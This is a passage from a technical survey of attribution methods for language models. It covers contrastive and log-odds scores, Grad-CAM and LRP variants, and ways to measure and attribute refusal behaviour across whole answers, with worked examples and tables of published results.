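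This sorting involves a good deal of judgement. Before discussing their definitions, two annotators agreed on the category in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of the EvalPlus cases. A more objective test masked the highest-scoring tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction. Over 60 failures, this required masking an average of 1.7 tokens with the version of LRP that Tan and colleagues used, and 3.7 with a standard gradient method. The highest-scoring tokens evidently affect the prediction, but it is unclear how much the foil contributed to finding them, because the new prediction did not have to be the foil and there was no comparison with attributions of the wrong token's logit alone.

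Tan and colleagues also reused the IFEval pairs on larger models. The logit differences mostly fell, and the words of the instruction began to count clearly against the wrong token. Keeping the pair fixed allows this comparison, but some of the improvement comes from selection, because the pairs were all cases where the smallest model clearly preferred the wrong token, and almost any other model would have done better on them.

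Tan and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the exact foil by making three alternative pairs for each of 12 failures. Of the ten tokens that most favoured the wrong output, an average of 7.51 stayed in the top ten. This overlap is high, because two random sets of ten tokens from a 54-token prompt, the average length for IFEval, would share about two.

It is also a fairly gentle test, because the alternatives were all plausible at the same point in the same answer, so they were probably similar, and every difference includes the wrong token's logit. Even so, about a quarter of the top ten changed. In Yin and Neubig's example, "crying" and "walking" are both plausible foils for "barking", but they produce different top-ranked words.

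### When a foil changes almost nothing

In some models, contrastive and plain scores are nearly interchangeable. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared them in text classifiers built from RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. On two sentiment tasks with only positive and negative classes, RoBERTa's contrastive and plain LRP scores had a correlation above 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with two classes, plain LRP already compares one class with the other.

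The arithmetic of training points to a more specific reason. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits always add up to zero, so with only two outputs they are equal and opposite. Each training step then moves the two outputs' stored vectors by equal amounts in opposite directions. Adam preserves this symmetry, because reversing a gradient's sign reverses its update. The sum of the two vectors therefore stays near its small random starting value, while their difference grows. The earlier layers also learn only through that difference. After enough training, z₂ is close to −z₁, and

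z₁ − z₂ ≈ 2z₁

The contrast doubles every score and leaves the order alone.

With more classes, the gradients still add up to zero, but this ties a logit to the sum of all the others and not to any one of them. Two logits can rise together as long as the rest fall. Eberle and colleagues tested this situation on biographies of people in five medical occupations and on encyclopedia articles about eight classes of animals. The table gives the Spearman correlations between contrastive and plain scores across three sizes of each model:

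| Model | Five occupations | Eight animal classes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

RoBERTa and GPT-2 have a classification layer with one logit per class. T5 generates its label as text, so the attribution explains the logit of one token in its full vocabulary. Evidence that a label should come next supports every label word, and contrasting with a foil removes this shared evidence. That may be why T5's two sets of scores differ the most, although T5 also has a different architecture.

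A language model that predicts ordinary text has far more evidence of this kind. A prompt's grammar, topic, language and format each support thousands of tokens at once, and the most likely alternatives to a word usually share nearly all of that support. Near-perfect correlations in a sentiment classifier are therefore no reason to expect them in a chatbot.

Eberle and colleagues found that contrastive and plain scores were more similar when the classifier was more confident in its label. In one biography of a nurse, adding a foil changed the highest-scoring word from "worked" to "abortion".

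They also asked people to mark the words that justified a label in 100 of the biographies, with three annotators for each. Some annotators answered questions such as "why is this person described as a surgeon?", and others answered questions with a foil, such as "why a surgeon rather than a physician?". People marked four words on average when the question had a foil, compared with eight when it didn't. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only when the question had no foil, which makes sense because physicians have medical degrees too.

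Otherwise, people mostly chose the same words for both questions. Across all occupations, the model's contrastive and plain scores matched the human choices about equally well. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, differed by at most 0.06. Eberle and colleagues did not collect human choices for the animal task.

They conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. But people asked "why a surgeon?" may already have other occupations in mind, which would fit Miller's account of unspoken foils. Naming a foil also changes little in this task. The word "dental", for example, appeared in all the dentists' biographies and distinguishes dentists from each of the other four occupations.

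### A contrast with every alternative

The log-probability contains a contrast with every alternative at once. Its gradient is ∇zₜ minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. Because the probabilities add up to 1, ∇zₜ can go inside the sum:

∇log pₜ = Σₖ pₖ (∇zₜ − ∇zₖ)

Each term is a contrastive gradient with foil k, weighted by the probability of that foil. (The term for k = t is zero.) In the three-input model, this gives

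0.119 × (0, 2, 0) + 0.0008 × (3, 2, 2) = (0.0024, 0.240, 0.0016)

which matches the earlier result for log p_A. The marking ranks first because breed B is about 150 times as likely as the teapot, so its contrast dominates the sum.

The weights of the alternatives add up to only 1 − pₜ. Dividing the weighted sum by this total gives the gradient of the log-odds, which is a true average over foils. In the example, this gradient is (0.020, 2.00, 0.013), almost the same as the result with breed B as the only foil.

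Explaining the log-odds is therefore a reasonable choice for someone without a foil in mind, but the weights depend on the probabilities the model assigned to the alternatives, and the most likely alternatives may not be the ones the person wants to know about. If the most likely alternatives to a word are its synonyms, the attribution mostly explains the choice between synonyms. If a model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.001, that answer hardly affects the average unless the wrong answer had a probability very close to 1. Someone investigating the error should name the correct answer as the foil.

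The formula carries over to gradient × input, but not to the gradient norm, which takes the length only after adding up the terms. Integrated Gradients uses the same weighted sum at each step, with weights that change along the path. For erasure, let cₖ be the contrastive score of an input part with foil k. The score for the log-probability is then

log Σₖ pₖ exp(cₖ)

with the probabilities from the full input. For small effects this is close to the weighted average of the contrastive scores, but the exponential gives extra weight to foils that the input part was suppressing. Removing the fur in the example makes the teapot 20 times as likely relative to breed A. The erasure score for fur is therefore 0.015, about six times its gradient score, even though the teapot remains unlikely.

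Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves a matching theorem for Grad-CAM. If Eₖ is the map for the logit of class k, before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, then the map for the probability of class t is

pₜ Σₖ pₖ (Eₜ − Eₖ)

One intermediate line of the proof has the sign reversed, but the final formula is correct. Cai illustrates the formula with an image of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. In the ResNet-18 classifier, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, but the probability map did not because it subtracts the boxer's map.

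The formula also predicts when the probability map will fail. ResNet-18 gave an image of an axolotl a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, so every alternative had almost no weight, and the map failed to highlight the animal. To fix this, Cai explains the sum zₜ + log pₜ. The resulting map is close to the plain logit map when the prediction is confident, and the contrast with the alternatives also contributes when it is less confident.

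Adding the logit also brings back the evidence that the contrast removed. In the three-input model, the gradient of Cai's quantity is about (3.00, 2.24, 0.00), which puts fur first again. A shift common to all the logits would also change the quantity. The log-odds avoid the vanishing weights without this drawback, because the weights of the alternatives always sum to 1.

The same algebra explains an odd result from Prabhushankar and colleagues. When they used the predicted class, bull mastiff, as its own foil, the map highlighted the cat. They interpret the map as showing what kept the network from being completely confident. The explained quantity in this case is −log pₜ, and its gradient is a weighted sum of the differences ∇zₖ − ∇zₜ, each representing the evidence for an alternative class k over the predicted class t.

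### Equal weights or probability weights

Subtracting every alternative works well only with suitable weights. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, show why with two toy networks. In the first, a hidden unit contributes strongly to two outputs. Plain LRP gives this unit the most relevance for either output, although the unit doesn't help distinguish them. In the second, an existing contrastive version of LRP subtracts all the alternatives with equal weights. The subtractions for two alternatives together cancel the relevance of the most important unit, so the method attributes the output to the wrong input.

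Equal weights are especially unsuitable for ImageNet, which has about 60 classes of birds. If the target is a bird, each similar species gets the same small weight as a teapot or a minibus. Iwana and colleagues instead start LRP from the derivatives of the softmax, pₜ(1 − pₜ) for the target and −pₜpₖ for each alternative k. In a photograph of a spider in its web, their method removed the spider almost entirely from the map for "spider web". The method worked badly when the target was a minor part of the picture, because the evidence for other classes overwhelmed the evidence for the target.

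This procedure resembles attributing the probability but differs in where two classes' maps cancel. LRP divides up whatever relevance it starts with, so the maps cancel at a pixel that supplies the same share of both logits. In the gradient formula, they cancel where the pixel has the same effect on both logits.

Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang proposed a more general version in 2022. Their weighted contrast takes any attribution φ that works backwards through the network and subtracts the scores for the other classes:

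φᵢ(t) − Σₛ αₛ φᵢ(s), with αₛ = exp(zₛ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where both sums leave out the target t. The weight αₛ equals pₛ / (1 − pₜ), so if φ is the gradient, the weighted contrast is exactly the gradient of the log-odds. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments. They point out that researchers had computed heatmaps from probabilities before, so the main value of the 2022 work is its proof that such maps are contrastive.

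In their first experiment, Eriksson and colleagues used nine ImageNet classifiers and explained four quantities: the target's logit alone, and that logit minus the average of the rivals, the strongest rival or the weighted rivals. They then changed each pixel by up to 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of its score's sign. These changes raised the target's logit when the scores came from the plain logit or the average contrast, and raised the target's probability and the classifier's accuracy when they came from the strongest-rival or weighted contrast.

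The second experiment used a classifier of 200 bird species and images where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. Eriksson and colleagues kept only the regions with positive or negative scores and blurred the rest. They then measured each species' share of the probability that the top two had between them. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

| Species explained and regions kept | Share in the full image | Share with logit map | Share with weighted contrast |
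|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely, positive | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Most likely, negative | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second most likely, positive | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second most likely, negative | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The weighted contrast was much better at finding the regions that favoured one species over the other. Eriksson and colleagues call such results "very expected", because a map computed from the probability should do better than a logit map on a test scored in probability. In this experiment the map and the test match even more closely, because the share depends only on the difference between the top two logits, and the weighted contrast explains almost exactly that difference when two species dominate. The experiment is a useful check that the algebra works on real networks, but it cannot show which quantity is better to explain.

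The contrast made much less difference when one species dominated. On images where the runner-up's probability was below 0.1, the top species had an average share of 0.985. Keeping the positive regions left it at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. Keeping the negative regions lowered it to 0.442 and 0.351, respectively.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the weights in these images are spread over many unlikely classes, whose maps largely cancel each other out. They also found that gradients tend to be larger for higher logits, so the dominant class's map outweighs the rest. This agrees with what Eberle and colleagues found for confident text classifiers. A hand-chosen foil can still be useful in such cases, for example when a model is confident and wrong.

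### Explaining a prediction without a target

The log-odds remove the need for a foil but not for a target. Sometimes the target is arbitrary too, because a translation can continue with any of several good words. Liu and colleagues handle this by choosing a direction in the space of the model's final hidden state h. If Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the embedding of token i, the token's score is

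‖vᵀJᵢ‖

where the vector v is the direction of interest. The score measures how far a small change in the token's embedding could move h along v.

With wₖ as the stored vector for token k, several of the quantities discussed so far correspond to a direction. Liu and colleagues test the logit, the whole distribution and the model's confidence:

| Explained quantity | Direction v |
|---|---|
| Logit of t | wₜ |
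| Logit difference between t and foil k | wₜ − wₖ |
| Log-probability of t | wₜ − Σₖ pₖwₖ |
| Whole distribution | The direction in which a small shift of h changes the probabilities most |
| Confidence | h / ‖h‖ |

The direction for the whole distribution takes some work to find. The usual measure of how much a distribution has changed is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Its slope at the actual input is therefore zero for every token, and an ordinary gradient would score them all zero. Liu and colleagues use its curvature instead. If a small shift of h changes each logit zₖ by δₖ, the divergence is approximately

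¼ Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ pₖ (δⱼ − δₖ)²

This sum contrasts every pair of outputs, weighting each pair by the probabilities of both. Liu and colleagues find the direction in which shifting h by a given length makes the sum largest, which is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix. On passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, this direction accounted for about 37% of the distribution's total sensitivity. Using up to 256 directions improved the results only slightly.

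The direction for confidence comes from writing h as its length times a unit vector. If the unit vector stays fixed, increasing the length multiplies every logit by the same factor, which makes the distribution more peaked and always lowers its entropy, the standard measure of how spread out it is. Ranking tokens by their effect on the length is then the same as ranking them by their effect on the entropy.

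In practice the unit vector changes too. Liu and colleagues take h after the model's final normalisation. In these models, that step fixes the vector's length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, so the length of h can vary only because those constants differ. Much of the model's confidence therefore probably depends on the direction of h, which this score leaves out.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 LAMBADA passages and 1,000 translations from German to English. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and combined the resulting drops in the log-probability of the correct word into one figure. Averaging their figures over the six models gives the following results, where a larger drop is better:

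| Explained quantity and method | LAMBADA | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Logit, Integrated Gradients | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| Logit, input × gradient | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Logit, gradient norm | 1.48 | 1.08 |
| Whole distribution | 1.53 | 1.17 |
| Confidence | 1.56 | 1.12 |

Across the 12 combinations of six models and two datasets, the better of the distribution and confidence scores significantly beat the better of Integrated Gradients and input × gradient in 10. One result was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients won on translation with the largest Gemma model. It no longer won there when Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with a padding token instead of zeros.

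The main comparison changes both the method and the explained quantity. The last three rows of the table change only the quantity, since all three use the length of a gradient. Explaining the whole distribution beat explaining the logit in all 12 settings, by 0.01 to 0.14. Explaining confidence beat explaining the logit in eight settings, tied in one and lost in three, with the largest gains on the Qwen models. The choice of quantity therefore had a consistent but mostly small effect.

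Liu and colleagues find it surprising that scores computed without a target did so well on a test of a single word. They suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most. A simpler possibility is that the test favours scores that explain normalised quantities, as in the bird experiment. The test measures the drop in the target's log-probability, but every score that used the target explained its raw logit. The experiment did not include a score for the target's log-probability, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

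Scores without a target have a clearer advantage when the prediction has no single right answer. In a translation of Dante, Llama spread its probability over many possible phrasings of one line. Attributing the logit of any one word would explain only one phrasing, while the score for the whole distribution identified the Italian phrase that they all translate.

In another example, the model continued a series of numbers from a chaotic system, and its prediction formed a bell curve over about 20 numbers. The logit attribution for the correct number, 84, identified only the inputs that favoured 84 over its neighbours or raised its score in general. The distribution score was weak for the early part of the series, perhaps because it also counts changes among tokens that aren't numbers. Liu and colleagues consider the confidence score the most informative of the three here because it relates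 to the width of the bell curve.

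## Scores for whole answers and for behaviours such as refusal

Attributing the whole next-token distribution removes the need for a target, but it still explains a single prediction. Many questions about language models concern a whole answer, such as why a model refused a request. A model can refuse in thousands of different wordings, so refusal is a set of answers. Its probability is a sum over that set:

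P(refusal | x) = Σ p(y | x), over every answer y that counts as a refusal

Part of an input can make one refusal more likely and another less likely by the same amount, which leaves the total probability of refusal unchanged. That part gets credit when f is the probability of one of those refusals, but none when f is the total. The total also depends on which answers the researcher counts as refusals.

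### An invented example

Suppose a model can open its answer in only three ways, and the opening settles whether it refuses. The prompt contains a style cue, such as a request for a particular tone, and a topic cue that names a sensitive subject. The probabilities below are invented:

| Prompt | "I can't" | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Without the style cue | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
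| Without the topic cue | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Erasure gives these scores:

| Explained quantity | Style cue | Topic cue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I can't" | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Log-probability of "I can't" | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Log-ratio of "I can't" to "Sure" | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| Probability of refusing | 0 | 0.45 |

The style cue affects only how the model refuses, yet it ranks first when f is the probability or log-probability of "I can't". When f instead contrasts "I can't" with "Sure", the topic cue ranks first, but the style cue still scores 1.25. The contrast cancels evidence shared by "I can't" and "Sure", so it doesn't remove the effect of the style cue, which moves probability between "I can't" and "Sorry".

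The style cue's score cancels out when summed over the refusals. For the probability of "Sorry", the style cue scores −0.50 and the topic cue scores 0.15. Adding these to their scores for "I can't" gives 0 for the style cue and 0.45 for the topic cue.

Many measures of refusal fall between the first row of scores and the last. If a scorer gives "I can't" a 1, "Sure" a 0 and "Sorry" a value c between 0 and 1, the style cue changes the average score by 0.50(1 − c) and the topic cue changes it by 0.30 + 0.15c. The style cue ranks first until c reaches about 0.31, above which the topic cue does.

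### Four measures of refusal

| Measure | Explained quantity | Needs new answers? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token score | Probability or log-ratio of openings such as "I" and "Sorry" | No | Helpful answers can start with the same token |
| Set phrase | Log-probability of a phrase such as "I can't" | No | Misses refusals in other words |
| Classifier score | A trained classifier's score for the answer, or a keyword rule's | Yes | Misclassifies some answers, often partial ones |
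| Judge model's grade | A language model's verdict under written instructions | Yes | Depends on the instructions and the judge |

First-token scores take the least compute, because one run of the model gives the probability of every possible first token. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its answers to harmful requests. On harmless requests, the first token varied more, and the most likely one, "Here", averaged 0.26. The token "I" is therefore a reasonable sign of refusal on those requests, but it would be a poor one for a prompt that asks for a first-person story.

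Using sets of tokens reduces the dependence on a single opening. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) contrasts eight refusal tokens, including "I", "Sorry" and "unable", with eight compliance tokens, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". It combines the logits in each set by taking the logarithm of their summed exponentials. With R as the refusal set and C as the compliance set, the difference between the two results is a log-ratio of probabilities:

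log Σ exp(zᵢ) over R − log Σ exp(zⱼ) over C = log (P(R) / P(C))

The gradient of the first term is an average of the refusal tokens' logit gradients, weighted by each token's share of P(R). An input that only moves probability from one refusal token to another therefore gets zero attribution. In the invented example, with "I can't" and "Sorry" in the same set, the style cue scores 0 and the topic cue scores 2.40.

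A set phrase is more specific than a first token. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) measured refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the log-probability of "I can't", combining the versions with two different apostrophe characters. They also labelled the model's full answers to 11,000 prompts. Of these answers, 3,516 were refusals, and the phrase covered about 88% of them.

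The phrase's log-probability had an AUROC of 0.764 on a balanced sample, so a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered prompt about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Although the phrase is common in refusals, its log-probability is only a moderately good guide to which prompts the model will refuse.

Habibi and colleagues also fitted a linear model that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from the language model's internal features. The cutoff that best separated refused prompts from answered ones was around −28, a probability of less than one in a trillion. They take this to mean that the phrase is improbable even when the model refuses. That is hard to reconcile with 88% coverage, since a model that usually opens its refusals with the phrase should give it a substantial probability. The linear model has no constant term, so its predictions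 may be far from the actual log-probabilities.

Coverage and AUROC compare different prompts, whereas attribution compares versions of the same prompt. In the invented example, "I can't" accounts for 78% of the refusals to the full prompt, but using it as the score still identifies the wrong cue. Higher coverage would not necessarily help, because the ranking also depends on how removing each cue changes the wording of the refusals.

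The best phrase to score also varies between models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined refusals that give no reason. GPT-4o produced 144 of these, and 72% were identical. Its standard wording began with "I'm sorry", so a score for the opening "I can't" would miss it. Llama-3.1-8B usually wrote "I can't fulfill that request." Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons, so any one phrase is less representative of their refusals.

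Rules and classifiers work on the finished answer, so they can recognise many wordings. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) counts an answer as a refusal if it begins with any of a list of strings, such as "sorry", "i cannot", "it's impossible" or "no,". This is quick and easy to reproduce, but on ordinary questions it would also count a correct answer that starts with "No," as a refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared phrase matching and a trained classifier, WildGuard, with the consensus of three human annotators. Phrase matching agreed with the consensus on 90.0% of answers and WildGuard on 96.3%. Most of the difficult answers were partly helpful, for example because the model asked for clarification or corrected a false premise.

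A judge model can grade almost any behaviour that someone can describe, and the grade doesn't have to be yes or no. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit for a search answer among its sources. It includes baselines in which a judge grades, from 0 to 1, how well a subset of the sources answers the question. That grade is the explained quantity, and the sources are the inputs.

### Fixed answers and new answers

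There are two ways to measure how part of a prompt affects a whole answer after altering that part. One is to compute the probability of the original answer under the altered prompt. The other is to let the model write a new answer and score that. Nguyen treats these methods as answering different questions, and recommends testing a whole-answer attribution by rescoring the original answer.

Rescoring is precise because it uses no random sampling. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* rescores the response without shortening the prompt. To remove a token, it averages the response's probability over every token that could appear there, weighting each by its probability given the rest of the prompt. The score therefore measures the effect of knowing which token was there.

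Rescoring measures how inputs affect the exact wording of the answer, which may have little to do with the decision to refuse. If a model writes "I can't help with fireworks", deleting "fireworks" from the prompt makes that sentence very unlikely, even if the model would still refuse in different words. A long refusal adds many more tokens to the score, and most of them are explanations or apologies that come after the model has already refused.

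If a classifier reads only the answer, and the answer is held fixed, the classifier's score is the same for every version of the prompt. Every gradient, erasure score and Shapley value for the prompt is therefore zero. To attribute the score to the prompt, the calculation has to include how the prompt changes the model's answers.

Some judges take the prompt as input as well as the answer. Altering the prompt can then change the score even when the answer is fixed, but the attribution explains how the judge's score depends on the prompt instead of explaining the model's behaviour. If the model generates a new answer for each altered prompt, the alteration affects both the model and the judge, and the score mixes the two effects. Always giving the judge the original prompt removes the alteration's direct effect on the judge, which then scores whether each answer refuses the original request.

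### The gradient of an average score

When a model samples its answers at random, the natural quantity to explain is the average score over all possible answers. If g(y) is the score of answer y, this average is

E[g(y)] = Σ g(y) p(y | x)

The prompt x affects only the probabilities, as long as the scorer reads only the answer. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so

∇E[g(y)] = E[g(y) ∇log p(y | x)]

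To estimate the right-hand side, a program samples several answers, computes the gradient of each answer's log-probability while treating the answer as fixed, multiplies each gradient by the answer's score and averages the results. The scorer does not have to be differentiable, so it could be a keyword rule or a human reader.

This identity connects the two approaches. If g is 1 for refusals and 0 for other answers, the average score is the probability of refusing. Dividing both sides by that probability gives

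∇log P(refusal | x) = the average of ∇log p(y | x) over the model's refusals

The gradient for one fixed refusal is one sample of the gradients that are averaged over possible refusals. An input that affects only the wording makes some refusals more likely and others less likely, and these effects cancel in the average.

The gradient of the log-odds of refusing is the average of ∇log p(y | x) over refusals minus its average over all other answers. This is a contrastive attribution that compares two groups of answers instead of a target and a foil.

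The identity requires the log-probabilities of the distribution that the program samples from, and many programs exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. It also doesn't help when a model always picks its most likely token. A tiny change to the prompt's embeddings then usually leaves the answer unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Erasure still works in that case.

The estimate can also be very noisy, because the gradient for a long answer sums contributions from hundreds of tokens. Subtracting a constant from g, such as the average score, often reduces the noise. This doesn't change the expected result, because ∇log p(y | x) averages to zero over all answers.

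### How many answers are enough?

Erasure with new answers has a simpler source of noise. If a model refuses with probability q and a yes/no judge labels n independent answers, the standard error of the measured refusal rate is

√(q(1 − q) / n)

A refusal rate estimated from 20 answers has a standard error of 0.11 when the true rate is one half. An erasure score is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is about 0.16. Detecting an effect of 0.05 with reasonable confidence requires a standard error of about 0.025, which takes about 800 answers for each version of the prompt.

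Rankings are especially vulnerable to sampling error because the top word ranks first partly by chance. The error in the original prompt's rate shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect the order, but each altered prompt has its own error. If none of the words in a 100-word prompt had any effect, the largest error among the 100 altered prompts would typically be about 0.28 with 20 answers per prompt, which is as large as many real effects.

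Averaging over many prompts makes smaller effects visible. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied how single words affect eight language models, sampling 10 answers per prompt in most tests and 20 in some. In one test, which used harmless requests that the models tended to refuse, replacing one influential word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that the researchers expected to have no effect changed the rate by at most 2 points.

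The synonyms did not always preserve the request. Zhang and colleagues used two other language models to check the replacements. One classified 61% of them as the same request, and the other classified 79% that way. Among the replacements that passed both checks, the effect was smaller, at 2 to 16 points. Part of the original effect may therefore have come from changing the request, though single words still mattered.

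Sampling also affects Shapley values. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) generates an answer for each subset of the prompt's parts and converts it to a number, such as its similarity to the original answer. Completeness, the property that the scores add up to the total, holds because the value of each intermediate subset enters the sum with both a plus and a minus sign and cancels. If the program generates a new answer each time it needs a subset's value, the values can differ and fail to cancel, so the scores may not add up to the total.

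Naudot and colleagues restore completeness by storing the value for each subset and reusing it. This also saves computation, but the scores are still random, so a second run with new stored answers would give different scores. Each run's scores would be complete for the answers stored in that run. Without storage, the scores still add up to the right total on average. In either case, a word with no influence on the model will rarely get a score of exactly zero.

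### Turning text into a number

Many commercial models return only text, so nobody outside the company can rescore a fixed answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, address this with a framework called MExGen. It attributes the output of a "scalarizer", their name for a function that turns a text output into a number. They compare six:

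- **Log Prob** is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens, given the altered prompt.
- **Sim** is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the new and original answers.
- **BERT** matches the tokens of the two answers by their embeddings and measures how well they correspond.
- **BART** is the log-probability that a second model would write the original answer when given the new one.
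- **SUMM** is a close relative of BART, based on code in the SHAP library.
- **Log NLI** is the log-odds, according to another model, that one answer logically follows from the other.

Log Prob rescores a fixed answer, and the other five score new text. None of the six measures a behaviour directly. The similarity scores measure how much the answer changed, including, to some extent, changes in wording. In the invented example, if "Sorry" has a similarity of 0.8 to "I can't" and "Sure" has a similarity of 0, the style cue scores 0.10 and the topic cue 0.42. If the similarity for "Sorry" were only 0.2, the style cue would rank first.

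Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scalarizers on news summaries and on questions about a paragraph. Log Prob rankings clearly differed from the others. The rankings from BERT and SUMM had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 on the summaries and 0.83 on the questions. The two tasks also used different models and attribution methods, so the task may not be the only cause of the difference between these correlations.

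They then removed the highest-scoring parts of the input and measured how much the output changed according to three of the scalarizers. As expected, an attribution generally did best when the test used the scalarizer it was computed with. Log Prob did well on all three tests, and they recommend it when probabilities are available. Good results on all three tests are better evidence for Log Prob than a good result on its own scale alone. But all three tests measure change from the original text, so they don't show that Log Prob would identify the cause of a refusal.

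In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company, more people thought that BERT explained how the model had produced a summary than thought Log Prob did. The shares were 55% and 35% with one attribution method, and 60% and 34% with another. The participants saw only the text and the highlighted passages, and could not see which passages the model had used, so their answers show only which explanations seemed convincing.

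Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, use scores of new answers for a different purpose. Their method, CELL, searches for a small edit to the prompt that changes the answer in a specified way. They call the result a contrastive explanation, but it is closer to a counterfactual. The search has four steps:

1. Split the prompt into short pieces, mask some of them and have a second model fill the gaps.
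2. Generate an answer to each edited prompt.
3. Score each new answer against the original one.
4. Stop if a score passes a threshold, or continue from the most promising edits.

In one example, a model gave an informative answer when the prompt asked about the most important part of its job instead of the worst part. The user chooses the scoring function, which can measure, for example, how much less helpful the new answer is or whether it contradicts the original answer. Luss and colleagues also used a judge model to grade qualities such as helpfulness and averaged its grades over repeated queries.

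The choice of function affected how often the search succeeded. These are the success rates on 500 prompts about moral questions:

| Words per piece | Less helpful, Llama-3.1-8B | Contradicts, Llama-3.1-8B | Less helpful, Llama-3.1-70B | Contradicts, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 58% | 88% | 66% |
| 2 | 95% | 71% | 95% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 68% | 93% | 78% |

For many prompts, the search found an edit that made the answer less helpful but none that reversed it. The two functions have different scales, so part of the gap may come from the thresholds. Luss and colleagues don't report whether the two searches edited the same words, which would test more directly whether the score changes the explanation.

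Randomness is a particular problem for this kind of search because the search tries many edits and keeps one whose answer happened to pass the threshold. In a separate test, the share of CELL's answers that contradicted the original rose from 75% at the lowest sampling temperature to 84% at the highest. A higher temperature makes answers more random, so some of the additional contradictions may have come from chance rather than the edit. Generating several more answers to the final prompt would show whether the change is reliable.

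### What counts as a refusal?

Judges need a rule for answers that are neither a plain refusal nor full compliance, and recent papers disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues count any answer in which the model states that it can't, won't or may not do what the user asked. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) looks instead at whether the model provided the requested content. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) looks for an explicit statement that the model will not or cannot do all or part of the task. The rules treat three kinds of answer as follows:

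| Answer | Zhang and colleagues | *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says no, then provides the content | Refusal | Not a refusal | Refusal |
| Gives a warning, then provides the content | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Not a refusal |
| Offers a safer alternative without saying no | Not a refusal | Refusal | Not a refusal |

Other papers add categories. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) has a label for partial compliance but combines it with refusal in its main comparison between judges and a human. Habibi and colleagues use a rubric with four types of refusal and five types of compliance, and "correction" appears in both lists.

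These rules can produce different attributions from the same answers. Suppose a word in the prompt makes a model begin half its answers with "I can't do that", but the model always provides the requested content, with or without the word. Erasing the word then lowers the refusal rate by 0.5 under the first rule and leaves it unchanged under the second. Both scores are correct, but the first measures the word's effect on how often the model states a refusal, while the second measures its effect on how often the model withholds the content.

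No published study appears to have defined refusal in two ways, attributed each to the words of a prompt, and compared the rankings. The nearest result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who shifted a model's hidden state in a direction associated with refusal. Explicit refusals rose by 8.6 percentage points, and substantially helpful answers fell by a similar 8.2 points. But the experiment changed the hidden state directly, so it doesn't show whether both measures would rank the same words highest. Zhang and colleagues list a separate count of refusals followed by compliance as a next step.

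The missing comparison would take fairly little work. A researcher could erase each word, store the new answers, label those answers under both rules, and compare the two rankings. Because both rules would label the same answers, differences in sampled text could not explain a disagreement.

### Errors in the classifier

Even with an agreed definition, a classifier makes mistakes, and these can enter the attribution. Let r be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the classifier detects and u the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. The measured refusal rate is

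sr + u(1 − r) = u + (s − u)r

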